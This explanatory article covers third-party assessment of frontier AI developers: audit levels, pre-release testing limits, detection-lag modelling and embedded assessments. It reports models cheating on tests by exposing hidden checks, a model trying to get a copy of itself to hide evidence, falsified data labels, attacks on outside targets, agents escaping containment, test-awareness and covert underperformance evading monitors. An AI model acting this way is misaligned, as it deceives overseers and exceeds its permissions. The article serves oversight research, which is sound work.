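# Third-party audit and assessment of frontier AI developers, and whether it comes in time

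## What is a third-party assessment of an AI developer, and when is it in time?

A third-party assessment of an AI developer is an examination of the company's models or practices by a body that the company neither owns nor runs. The term usually refers to assessments of frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. These companies do most of their own safety testing. For some years they have also let a small number of outside bodies, or assessors, test certain models shortly before release. In 2026, some companies also began to give assessors access to internal records and staff.

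Pressure for outside checks rose in the second half of 2026, after AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) escaped the secured environments developers had built to contain them. In late September, executives of six companies signed a White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The terms "auditor" and "evaluator" cover very different kinds of work.

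### Five kinds of outside check

The field has no settled vocabulary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) contains the most careful attempt at one. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024 and then founded AVERI, a non-profit that, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, campaigns for outside audits of AI companies.

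An **evaluation** is a measurement, in practice usually a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The evaluator sets questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests the biological capabilities of models, evaluated OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. They had agreed on five business days, but NPR reported that SecureBio got four and cut back the scope of its tests. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

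**Verification** determines whether a particular claim is true, such as a stated amount of computing power. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable one, automating research and development. METR (2026), a non-profit, reviewed this section using non-public material from the company and judged, in the original version of its review, that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This finding was about Anthropic's argument and did not settle how large the risk was, since a poorly supported conclusion can still be true.

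An **audit** is more systematic. A qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues count METR's earlier review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, among the first audits of a frontier developer. METR looked at the company's method, its evaluation results, its safeguards and how it deployed the models. But Brundage and colleagues also write that frontier AI auditing in their full sense of the term does not exist yet, and that work of this depth would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

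A **compliance review** checks whether a company follows a rule, which may be a law, an industry standard or a promise of its own. Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, from September 2026, is meant to include such reviews. Assessors from Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will work inside Anthropic and "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments", as the company put it in CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*. How useful such a review is depends on the rule. Existing regulation contains few substantive standards, as Brundage and colleagues point out, and mostly requires a developer to have a safety policy of some kind.

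A **rating** is a grade that an outsider gives, usually based on public documents. The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings grade the safety frameworks that developers publish. Raters don't need anyone's permission, but they cannot tell from a written policy whether staff follow it.

The developers' own account is narrower. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, leaves auditing and compliance assessment out of scope. It gives outsiders three functions. They can confirm the developer's work by re-running its tests or checking its reasoning. They can test the model by their own methods, including attempts to break its safeguards. Or they can supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks, which is useful but hardly a check on the developer. Developers are to bring assessors in "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals",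 and they decide for themselves when that is.

### Who does the work

Non-profits do much of the third-party assessment of AI developers. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, tests models, reviews developers' risk assessments and investigates incidents. It accepts no payment for this work, though companies have given it model access and usage credits, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Apollo Research specialises in deception by models, and Transluce in methods for examining models. All three signed agreements with OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will study whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect it, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of whether its models behave as intended.

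The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, also test models before release. Their tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models found safety problems that the developers fixed before launch. Brundage and colleagues still want private bodies to do most of the auditing, under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep specialists, and that an agency that both regulates and audits AI would hold a lot of power.

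Commercial assessors include Accenture's Faculty; Irregular, a security company that evaluated the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5; and Goodfire, which will analyse OpenAI's models during training. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, whereas METR would use its own funds for similar work at Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

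### Frontier AI auditing and its four levels

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with third-party evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both must be rigorous and based on deep, secure access to non-public information. The definition includes evaluation against standards because a company that claims only to have "thought about safety" would pass verification alone.

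The definition covers developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best, and mainly those that keep their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to themselves. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse;
- unintended behaviour of AI systems;
- theft of or tampering with models and data;
- harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence.

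Audits can vary enormously in depth, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level indicates how far a sceptic can trust the auditor's conclusion. It is not a grade for the company, because a very thorough audit could conclude with high confidence that the company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
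|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents on that system | Most of what the company states | Pilots already done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of model internals; samples of logs; records of computing use; unredacted safety arguments; past incidents; interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving | Early to mid-2026 |
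| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models including weights; training data; relevant internal communications; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Very little: that nobody has a wholly new way to cheat or break well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

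The conclusions an auditor could sign depend on the level. After a three-week AAL-1 audit, the auditor might report no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could say that the company's own test results held up when the tests were repeated, and that the company followed its release procedure for this model. At AAL-3, the auditor could rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 is for parties who assume that the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues have in mind an agreement between the United States and China.

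So AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits catch mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to catch fraud. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It estimates, with what it calls great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year.

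AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. The hardest obstacle is that an auditor at these levels must know that nothing important is missing from what the company shows. Very small acts can matter, such as an engineer switching off a safety feature or someone carrying the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. A full account of the company's computing power would expose large hidden training runs, but the methods for keeping one are immature.

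Secrecy is another obstacle, because the information an outsider would need to be convinced is often what a rival or a hostile state would most like to have. Cryptographic methods can in principle prove a statement about a model without revealing the model, but they are still too slow for practical use at scale. Trials of mutually confidential testing have involved only small models that were not in commercial use. Finally, even a complete assessment describes a company at only one moment, and auditors lack the tools to monitor a whole company continuously. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 in the table assume that heavy investment would begin soon after January 2026.

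### Why a company is a different object from a model

An assessor can judge one model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a finding about one part as if it held for the whole. A developer has many models, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and the assessor may have seen only the safest one. The developer may also change the instructions, filters or tools around a model after the test. The error can make a developer look safer or more dangerous than it is. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when software chains many of its actions together, and a model with worrying tendencies may be fairly safe behind strong controls.

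Three sources of risk don't depend on a model's release, and internal use is the clearest. On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic's research, and the models behind the speed-up it described were unreleased. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. An assessor who tested only models being prepared for release would have missed them. METR used staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The study comes close to AAL-2 in length and access, although METR's main questions concerned the pace of research.

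The second is information security. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have lost research secrets to theft. A thief who obtains a model's weights can run it without any of the safeguards on the public version. The third is decision-making. Commercial deadlines pressure safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a launch early. Testing the model won't show whether the company would postpone a release after a bad result, so an assessor needs to see release checklists and records of who overruled whom, and to talk with staff.

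METR had reached the same conclusion a year before its Anthropic study. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, at regular intervals, and to combine the results into a picture of the whole industry.

However, measurement gets harder as the scope of an assessment widens. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a single model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variance to the result. A company's people and habits add more. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture when they wrote.

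### Six dates and two lags

The timing of any case comes down to six dates:

1. The risk arises, for example because training gives a model a dangerous ability.
2. Someone notices: an engineer, an assessor, a victim.
3. A public signal appears, such as a press report, a leak or a warning from staff.
4. An assessor starts work.
5. The assessor publishes a finding.
6. Someone acts on it: the developer, a regulator, a customer.

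The order can change. An assessor who is already at work may be the one who notices, and a victim may go public before the developer knows anything. Two intervals matter most:

- **Detection lag** = date someone notices − date the risk arises.
- **Assessment lag** = date of the published finding − date of the first public signal.

The assessment lag is negative if the assessor publishes first.

In an invented example, a developer finishes training a model on 1 March and starts using it in its own research the same day, unaware that the model can get around the company's network controls. An engineer notices strange traffic in the logs on 21 March. A newspaper reports this on 10 April. The developer brings in an assessor, who starts on 20 April and publishes on 9 June. The developer cuts the model off from the internet on 20 June. The detection lag is 20 days (1 to 21 March) and the assessment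 lag is 60 days (10 April to 9 June). If the assessor had been working inside the company since February and had published on 31 March, the assessment lag would have been minus 10 days.

An assessment is in time if it comes early enough to change a decision about training, internal use or release. Suppose the developer released the model on 15 May. The finding of 9 June was then too late for that release and for three months of internal use, but in time for a training run planned for July. A lag in days therefore means little unless we know which decisions were made during it.

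The assessment lag also measures when outsiders learn the findings, and the developer may learn them sooner. AISI and CAISI reported problems that developers fixed before release, regardless of when the public read about them. Regulators, insurers and customers have to wait for publication.

An early finding can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, and return after each major training run, release or serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover the systems' daily behaviour.

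## How late can outside testing notice that a model has crossed a danger threshold?

A danger threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or regulator says stronger safeguards are needed. For example, OpenAI says a model reaches its "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026, two days before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that the model met this definition, after earlier saying only that it might.

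Astra became a skilled hacker at some point in training, not on 1 September. Nobody knows the exact day, because developers and assessors can detect a capability only by testing for it. They therefore have to estimate the detection lag for a threshold, and the estimate depends on how the tests work.

### What happens in a pre-release test

A test begins with the developer deciding what to hand over. For its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) got remote access to the final checkpoint (the finished version shortly before release) and a "railfree" version, which has no filters around it and does not refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), supplied a guide to Codex (its software for coding agents), and updated its answers to a questionnaire on risk.

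The railfree version matters because a refusal can hide an ability. When SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters, but the model itself still refused so often on most steps of a protein-design workflow that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining attempts. For Sol, SecureBio had a railfree version, which scored higher than any earlier model at designing genetic sequences that get past DNA suppliers' screening systems, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The method it found would be inconvenient in practice. The version meant for launch refused the task outright, so testing that version alone would not have revealed the ability.

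Once outside testers get access to a model, they may have only days to test it. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, and Astra for only four business days. Apollo Research had Astra for three days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the release. It had only two of those days to send large numbers of queries to a version whose reasoning it could see. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. A week is enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to write new ones for an unexpected ability or to repeat a test whose result looks odd.

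In its week with GPT-5.5, SecureBio ran four knowledge tests, including one with 322 questions on practical virology lab work. It also gave the model two groups of biology tasks to do on a computer and checked which requests it would refuse. Three staff scientists spent about 22 hours in open conversation with the two checkpoints and found that framing a request innocently sometimes weakened a refusal. But SecureBio did not systematically try to break the safeguards, so it could not say whether they would hold against a determined user. Apollo's tests of Astra looked for deception and sabotage instead, and METR mostly measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete.

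The developer may also have a say in what the evaluator publishes. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on Sol. METR writes that both sides understood this review as a check for confidential material, and that it changed none of METR's conclusions. Still, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that was based on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

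Some testing comes after the launch. SecureBio measured Sol's biological safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of trusted organisations. Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. This result came too late to inform the first release, though it could still inform a wider one. Errors also take time to surface. OpenAI published Astra's card on 3 September, and on 22 September it corrected the scores of a health test it had set up wrongly.

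### The finished model comes late

Even a flawless test just before release comes too late for any earlier internal use. Astra's hacking ability was high enough that OpenAI's rules required safeguards for internal use, and OpenAI paused internal work that did not comply.

A score also applies only to one version of a model, tested in one way. The later of the two GPT-5.5 checkpoints that SecureBio tested in April scored 53% on a test of very rare expert knowledge. In June, SecureBio reported that Sol scored 68% on the same test, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for GPT-5.5. The six-point difference may come from the checkpoint or from how SecureBio ran the test. A difference that large could change whether a model is judged to have crossed a danger threshold.

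A finished model is also poor evidence of how it came to behave as it does. Suppose a model misbehaved often in the middle of training and hardly ever does at the end. Training may have removed the tendency, or it may have taught the model to misbehave only where no monitor would catch it. The final checkpoint can look the same in both cases. Apollo Research argues that outsiders should review the training runs. It concedes that developers know far more about their own runs, but finding out how scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend) arises takes a different expertise, which one assessor could build and use at several developers. The assessor could read confidential material and publish only the conclusion.

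Testing more often would help assessors notice a crossed threshold sooner. UK AISI describes a schedule of tests throughout a model's life. Assessors would test when a model beats the previous best on general benchmarks, including during training, and again when the developer changes the system substantially after release, for example by adding web search. They would also test when other people's research lets users draw new abilities out of the model. In that last case, a model can cross a threshold after release without any change to its weights, and a single test before launch would miss this.

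### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adapt its behaviour, for example by behaving more safely during tests. A model with this ability that can also deceive could look harmless in every test and act differently afterwards.

Testers can measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often its chain of thought mentions that it may be in a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported rates of 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py", which might hold the scoring program. In Apollo's tests of Astra, the rate was 41.1% at one reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. These rates come from different tests and do not form a clean trend. The fairest comparison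 is with GPT-5.5, which reached 27.7% at the setting where Astra reached 41.1%.

Models' awareness of being tested also seems to change their behaviour. Hobbhahn reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed this awareness, and less when researchers added it. This makes good results hard to interpret. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, given so much awareness and so little time to test.

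Outside tests can also overstate the danger. OpenAI's card describes a test in which UK AISI simulated difficult hacking exercises where internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are fake, the test overstates the danger. But AISI points out that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped, so Astra could also mistake real targets for fake ones and attack them.

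OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by having Astra and Sol each write the next turn in 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, or 53% fewer times for Astra. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra was flagged about 57% less often than Sol, so the awareness that Astra wrote down does not explain its better record.

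Awareness that Astra did not write down might. According to the same card, Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and can do more without written reasoning. When OpenAI told it to underperform in a test, it could do so without the monitors noticing, but this doesn't show that Astra hides anything unprompted.

METR had described this predicament in June. Sol visibly cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI reported incidents in which it tried to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. METR found this somewhat reassuring, reasoning that a company that detects and reports such incidents would probably also notice something worse. But it said it could become more worried about a future model that showed far fewer bad tendencies, since that model might have learned to evade detection.

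Ten weeks later OpenAI released Astra, a model that fits the description. In a test that offered a chance to cheat by attacking off-limits systems, Sol attacked in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes the difference to better alignment. It has some evidence for this, because it wrote several of its tests after Astra's training had ended, so Astra cannot have been trained on them. But Astra's clean record is also consistent with METR's worry, which METR considers impossible to rule out with a conventional pre-release test without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

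Researchers disagree about how badly testing has been damaged. OpenAI's Dan Selsam wrote, in a statement that NPR quotes, that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR there is now pretty strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks for any goal beyond the task in hand. If Mallen is right, tests of capability are more reliable than tests of behaviour, because a model that aims only at a high score has a reason to cheat but no reason to hide what it can do.

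### When the tasks run out

METR's main measure of capability is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which it estimates a model succeeds half the time. Task length here is the time a skilled person takes, which METR establishes for each software task it collects. A ten-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for ten hours on end, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

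The suite has 228 tasks, and only 5 of them would take a person 16 hours or longer. If a model solves nearly everything up to that length, its horizon lies somewhere above most of the tasks, and five tasks are too few to say where. With Sol, the result also depended on what METR did about cheating:

| Treatment of runs in which Sol cheated | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
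| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put code in its interim submissions that exposed the hidden checks, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate.

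None of the three treatments is obviously right. The usual rule counts a cheated run as a failure, because it doesn't prove that Sol could do the task properly. But Sol might have solved some of these tasks honestly without a shortcut, in which case the rule gives too low a figure. Counting cheated runs as successes treats cheating as programming skill. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which makes the interval extremely wide. METR does not consider any of the figures robust.

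The choice affects how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that under the usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest figure would be almost seven working weeks.

METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is sensible for a model that continues the trend. But outside testing is most needed for a model that leaps above the trend, and in that case the trend would mislead the assessor, leaving only the developer's own scores to rely on.

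Biology tests are reaching a different limit. Sol outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. A score of 68% leaves room for improvement, but no expert's score is high enough to help interpret a further ten-point gain.

### A model of the detection lag

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe mathematically how tests lag behind growing capability. They place all danger on a single scale, where the model's true level at time t is y_t, which nobody can see. Tests for level u have sensitivity r(u), and the estimate, ŷ, is the highest level that any test detects. Tests for levels above y_t never detect anything, because the model lacks the ability, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

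The distribution of the estimate follows in a few steps. Cut the scale into very thin slices of width du. In each slice below y_t, the tests detect the ability with probability r(u) × du. For the estimate to end up at ŷ or lower, the tests in every slice between ŷ and y_t must have missed. The probability of this is the product of all the terms 1 − r(u) × du. As the slices get thinner, the product turns into an exponential:

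F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to y_t.

F(ŷ) is the probability that the estimate is ŷ or lower. Now put a danger threshold at level c. The probability that the tests have missed the crossing so far is F(c), and the probability that they have detected it is 1 − F(c). With a constant sensitivity of k per level, the probability of detection is

1 − exp(−k × (y_t − c)).

When the model crosses the threshold, y_t equals c and this probability is zero, however good the tests are. It rises only as the model moves further past the threshold and more tests come within its reach, so some lag is unavoidable. For the same reason, the estimate averages about 1/k levels below the true level.

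Bova and colleagues ran simulations on a capability scale from 0 to 10, with the danger threshold at 5 and capability rising one level per time step. They chose these numbers only for illustration. The strong tests are four times as sensitive as the weak ones, and sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 per level reproduce the results.

| Set-up | Strong tests: mean lag | Strong tests: crossings missed | Weak tests: mean lag | Weak tests: crossings missed |
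|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sensitivity over the whole scale | 0.5 steps | Practically none | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| Sensitivity drops to 0.1 from level 6 upwards | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% | 1.27 steps | 40% |

The mean lag for the weak tests falls from 1.5 to 1.27 steps when the testing gets worse. The mean covers only the crossings that the tests detect, and many late detections have become misses, so they no longer raise it. Comparing systems by average lag alone would therefore favor the worse one.

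Where tests fall on the scale matters as much as how good they are. If the threshold lies beyond the level where tests become sparse, even the strong tests miss more than 80% of crossings. If evaluators concentrate on levels well above the threshold, they may still detect most crossings eventually, but about one step later and with little advance warning. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

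The paper also simulates what happens when competition reduces spending on new tests. Early spending pays for tests that track the danger well for a while. Then the models become too advanced for those tests, and the amount by which the tests underestimate the danger jumps just after the models cross the threshold. Until then everything looks under control, so the public may think the danger is well understood just when the tests are about to fail. Early detection also doesn't help much if staff with a deadline dismiss the first warning as a false alarm, another failure the paper describes.

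Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, takes up the same problem with METR's data on task length. In these simulations, carrying on as usual under a limited budget leads to substantial detection lags. Bova recommends wider use of METR's logistic estimator, which reduces them. The estimator fits a smooth curve to all the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / h)^b)

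Here h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the probability of success is one half, and b sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The curve probably helps because it uses every success and failure, while the highest-level estimate depends on a single test. If a model fails a four-hour task by bad luck but solves most tasks of similar length, the curve hardly changes. But a curve cannot replace missing tasks, as Sol's interval of 13 to 11,400 hours shows.

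Bova and colleagues do not expect the assumptions of their 2024 model to hold in practice. Danger has more than one dimension, and the worst cases may combine abilities, such as long-range planning with deception. Real tests also give false alarms. Sol's cheated successes would have been false alarms if METR had counted them. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that models do not hide what they can do. A model that deliberately underperforms makes the tests less sensitive at the levels that matter, so estimated danger could fall while real danger rises. It is also hard to infer r from any real set of tests. Bova and colleagues looked at evaluations by Apollo and METR but left a full case study to later work. Their model can therefore show what follows if testing has certain properties, but it cannot forecast the lag for Astra or its successors.

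### An illustration in months

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that sensitivity is a constant 2 per level and that capability grows by 0.25 level a month. Then t months after the crossing the model is 0.25t levels above the threshold, and the chance that the tests have detected it is

1 − exp(−2 × 0.25t) = 1 − exp(−0.5t).

The mean lag is 1/0.5 = 2 months. Half of all crossings come to light within 1.4 months and 90% within 4.6 months.

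If the tests stop half a level above the threshold, the model passes that point two months after the crossing, and the tests can no longer detect it. The probability that they miss the crossing for good is exp(−2 × 0.5) = exp(−1), or 37%. In the other 63% of cases, the mean lag is only about 0.8 months, so an annual report that gave only this mean would leave out the missed crossings and make the testing look better than it is.

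Release schedules add to the delay. If outsiders can run the full set of tests only before releases, and releases come three months apart, a crossing that the tests could already reveal goes undetected for another month and a half on average, until the next release. This raises the mean lag from 2 months to 3.5, not counting the time it takes to write a report.

In the same example, extending the test from four business days to the 20 that evaluators often consider necessary would delay a finding by about three weeks. If the extra time doubled the sensitivity to 4, the mean lag before a test could reveal the crossing would fall from 2 months to 1, which would roughly offset that delay. A longer test therefore need not mean a later warning, although nobody knows whether extra time improves sensitivity that much.

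### How far capability moves during a delay

What a lag costs depends on how fast models improve in the meantime. If the time horizon doubles every T months, then during a delay of L months it grows by a factor of 2^(L/T):

| Delay | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 45 days | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 3.5 months | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
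| 1 year | 16 | 8 | 3.3 |

A doubling time of four months is plausible for 2026. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The estimate for Sol in June 2026 was 11.3 hours, which is about two doublings in seven months, or one every three and a half months. This is only a rough check, because both estimates are uncertain and METR revised its task suite between them.

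If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.3 in 45 days and 8 in a year. Adding or removing a week of pre-release testing therefore makes little difference, but a yearly audit could find models with eight times the horizon of those in the previous audit.

The same formula can convert METR's uncertainty about Sol into months of progress. The gap between 11.3 and 71 hours is about 2.7 doublings, or ten to eleven months at this pace. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or 18 months. So the scoring of cheats alone left METR more uncertain about Sol than a delay of most of a year would have.

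Risk does not rise in proportion to the horizon, however. The measure covers software tasks at a 50% success rate, so it is a poor guide to biological risk or to attacks in which one failed attempt alerts the victim. Danger may barely change over several doublings of the horizon, then jump when a model masters the last step of an attack. The danger also depends on who can use the model and what safeguards are in place.

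## What do assessors gain from working inside the company?

In an embedded assessment, assessors work inside a developer, with nearly the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee. They can start earlier than pre-release testing, which begins only once a model is finished and the developer has decided to release it. They can also examine models that the developer never intends to release.

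In September 2026 two chief executives promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down, as The Straits Times reported, and committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) described what such promises could involve in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Most of them are affiliated with GovAI, which studies AI governance.

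Regulators in older industries already work inside the companies they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses may not kill animals for food unless a federal inspector is present.

### What an assessor can see only from inside

Many risks of internal use depend less on the model than on what surrounds it, such as the tools it can access and the systems that monitor it. A developer could build a copy of these systems for remote assessors. But the assessors would struggle to check that the copy was accurate, and the developer would have to update it constantly. When METR worked inside Anthropic in March 2026, it found a weakness that it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

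A developer's own figures can also mislead. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face occurred in a gap in that monitoring.

Embedded assessors can also follow a training run instead of judging only the finished model. For example, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% as OpenAI trained it to be more capable. An assessor with only the final version would have seen only the second figure. Assessors can test intermediate versions during training, so these tests need not delay a release.

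Deeper access can be safer than shallow access if the assessor works on site. A remote assessor needs login details that work over the internet, which a thief could steal and use, while an assessor on site can use a company laptop in a locked room. The developer does lose some control over what assessors learn, since they may overhear a conversation or hear from staff about worries that have not been raised with management. Charnock and colleagues count this among the developer's risks, but for everyone else it is a good reason to have assessors on site.

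### Seven design choices

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls on those agents; alignment of the models | All three, as a minimum |
| Information | Infrastructure; staff; documents | All three, with the access of internal staff who do similar work |
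| Duration | Fixed; flexible, until the work meets agreed criteria; continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | At the developer's choice; on a schedule; after set events; unannounced | Continuous presence, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Terms | Access rights; security rules; independence; legal protection | Agreement on all four before work starts |
| Publication | Nothing; a statement that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | Detailed reports at least every quarter |
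| Escalation | None; a senior employee responsible for safety; the board or a similar body; a government body | The senior employee, then the board; government at a later stage |

Evaluators assess monitoring by asking whether the monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they recognise harmful behaviour, and whether someone reviews the alert in time to prevent harm. Evaluators can measure some of this. For example, METR found in other research that letting monitors read an agent's reasoning raised their average catch rate from 52% to 80%.

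Security controls determine what an agent can reach if monitoring fails. Evaluators would check whether its permissions, passwords and computing power match its tasks. Charnock and colleagues know of no embedded assessment that has included this check, and developers may not want to show outsiders these sensitive controls.

Alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended, is harder to assess. Evaluators would look for training tasks that reward bad behaviour and ask whether current methods will still work on models three, six and twelve months from now. This takes a lot of computing power and the skills of a senior researcher.

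Evaluators need access to systems, staff and documents together because each can expose errors in the others. An engineer may describe a shortcut that no document mentions, and a test of the live system may contradict both the engineer and the documents. But live tests can set off false alarms or disrupt real work, and staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators cannot read. Documents may also end up in court, as when an American federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

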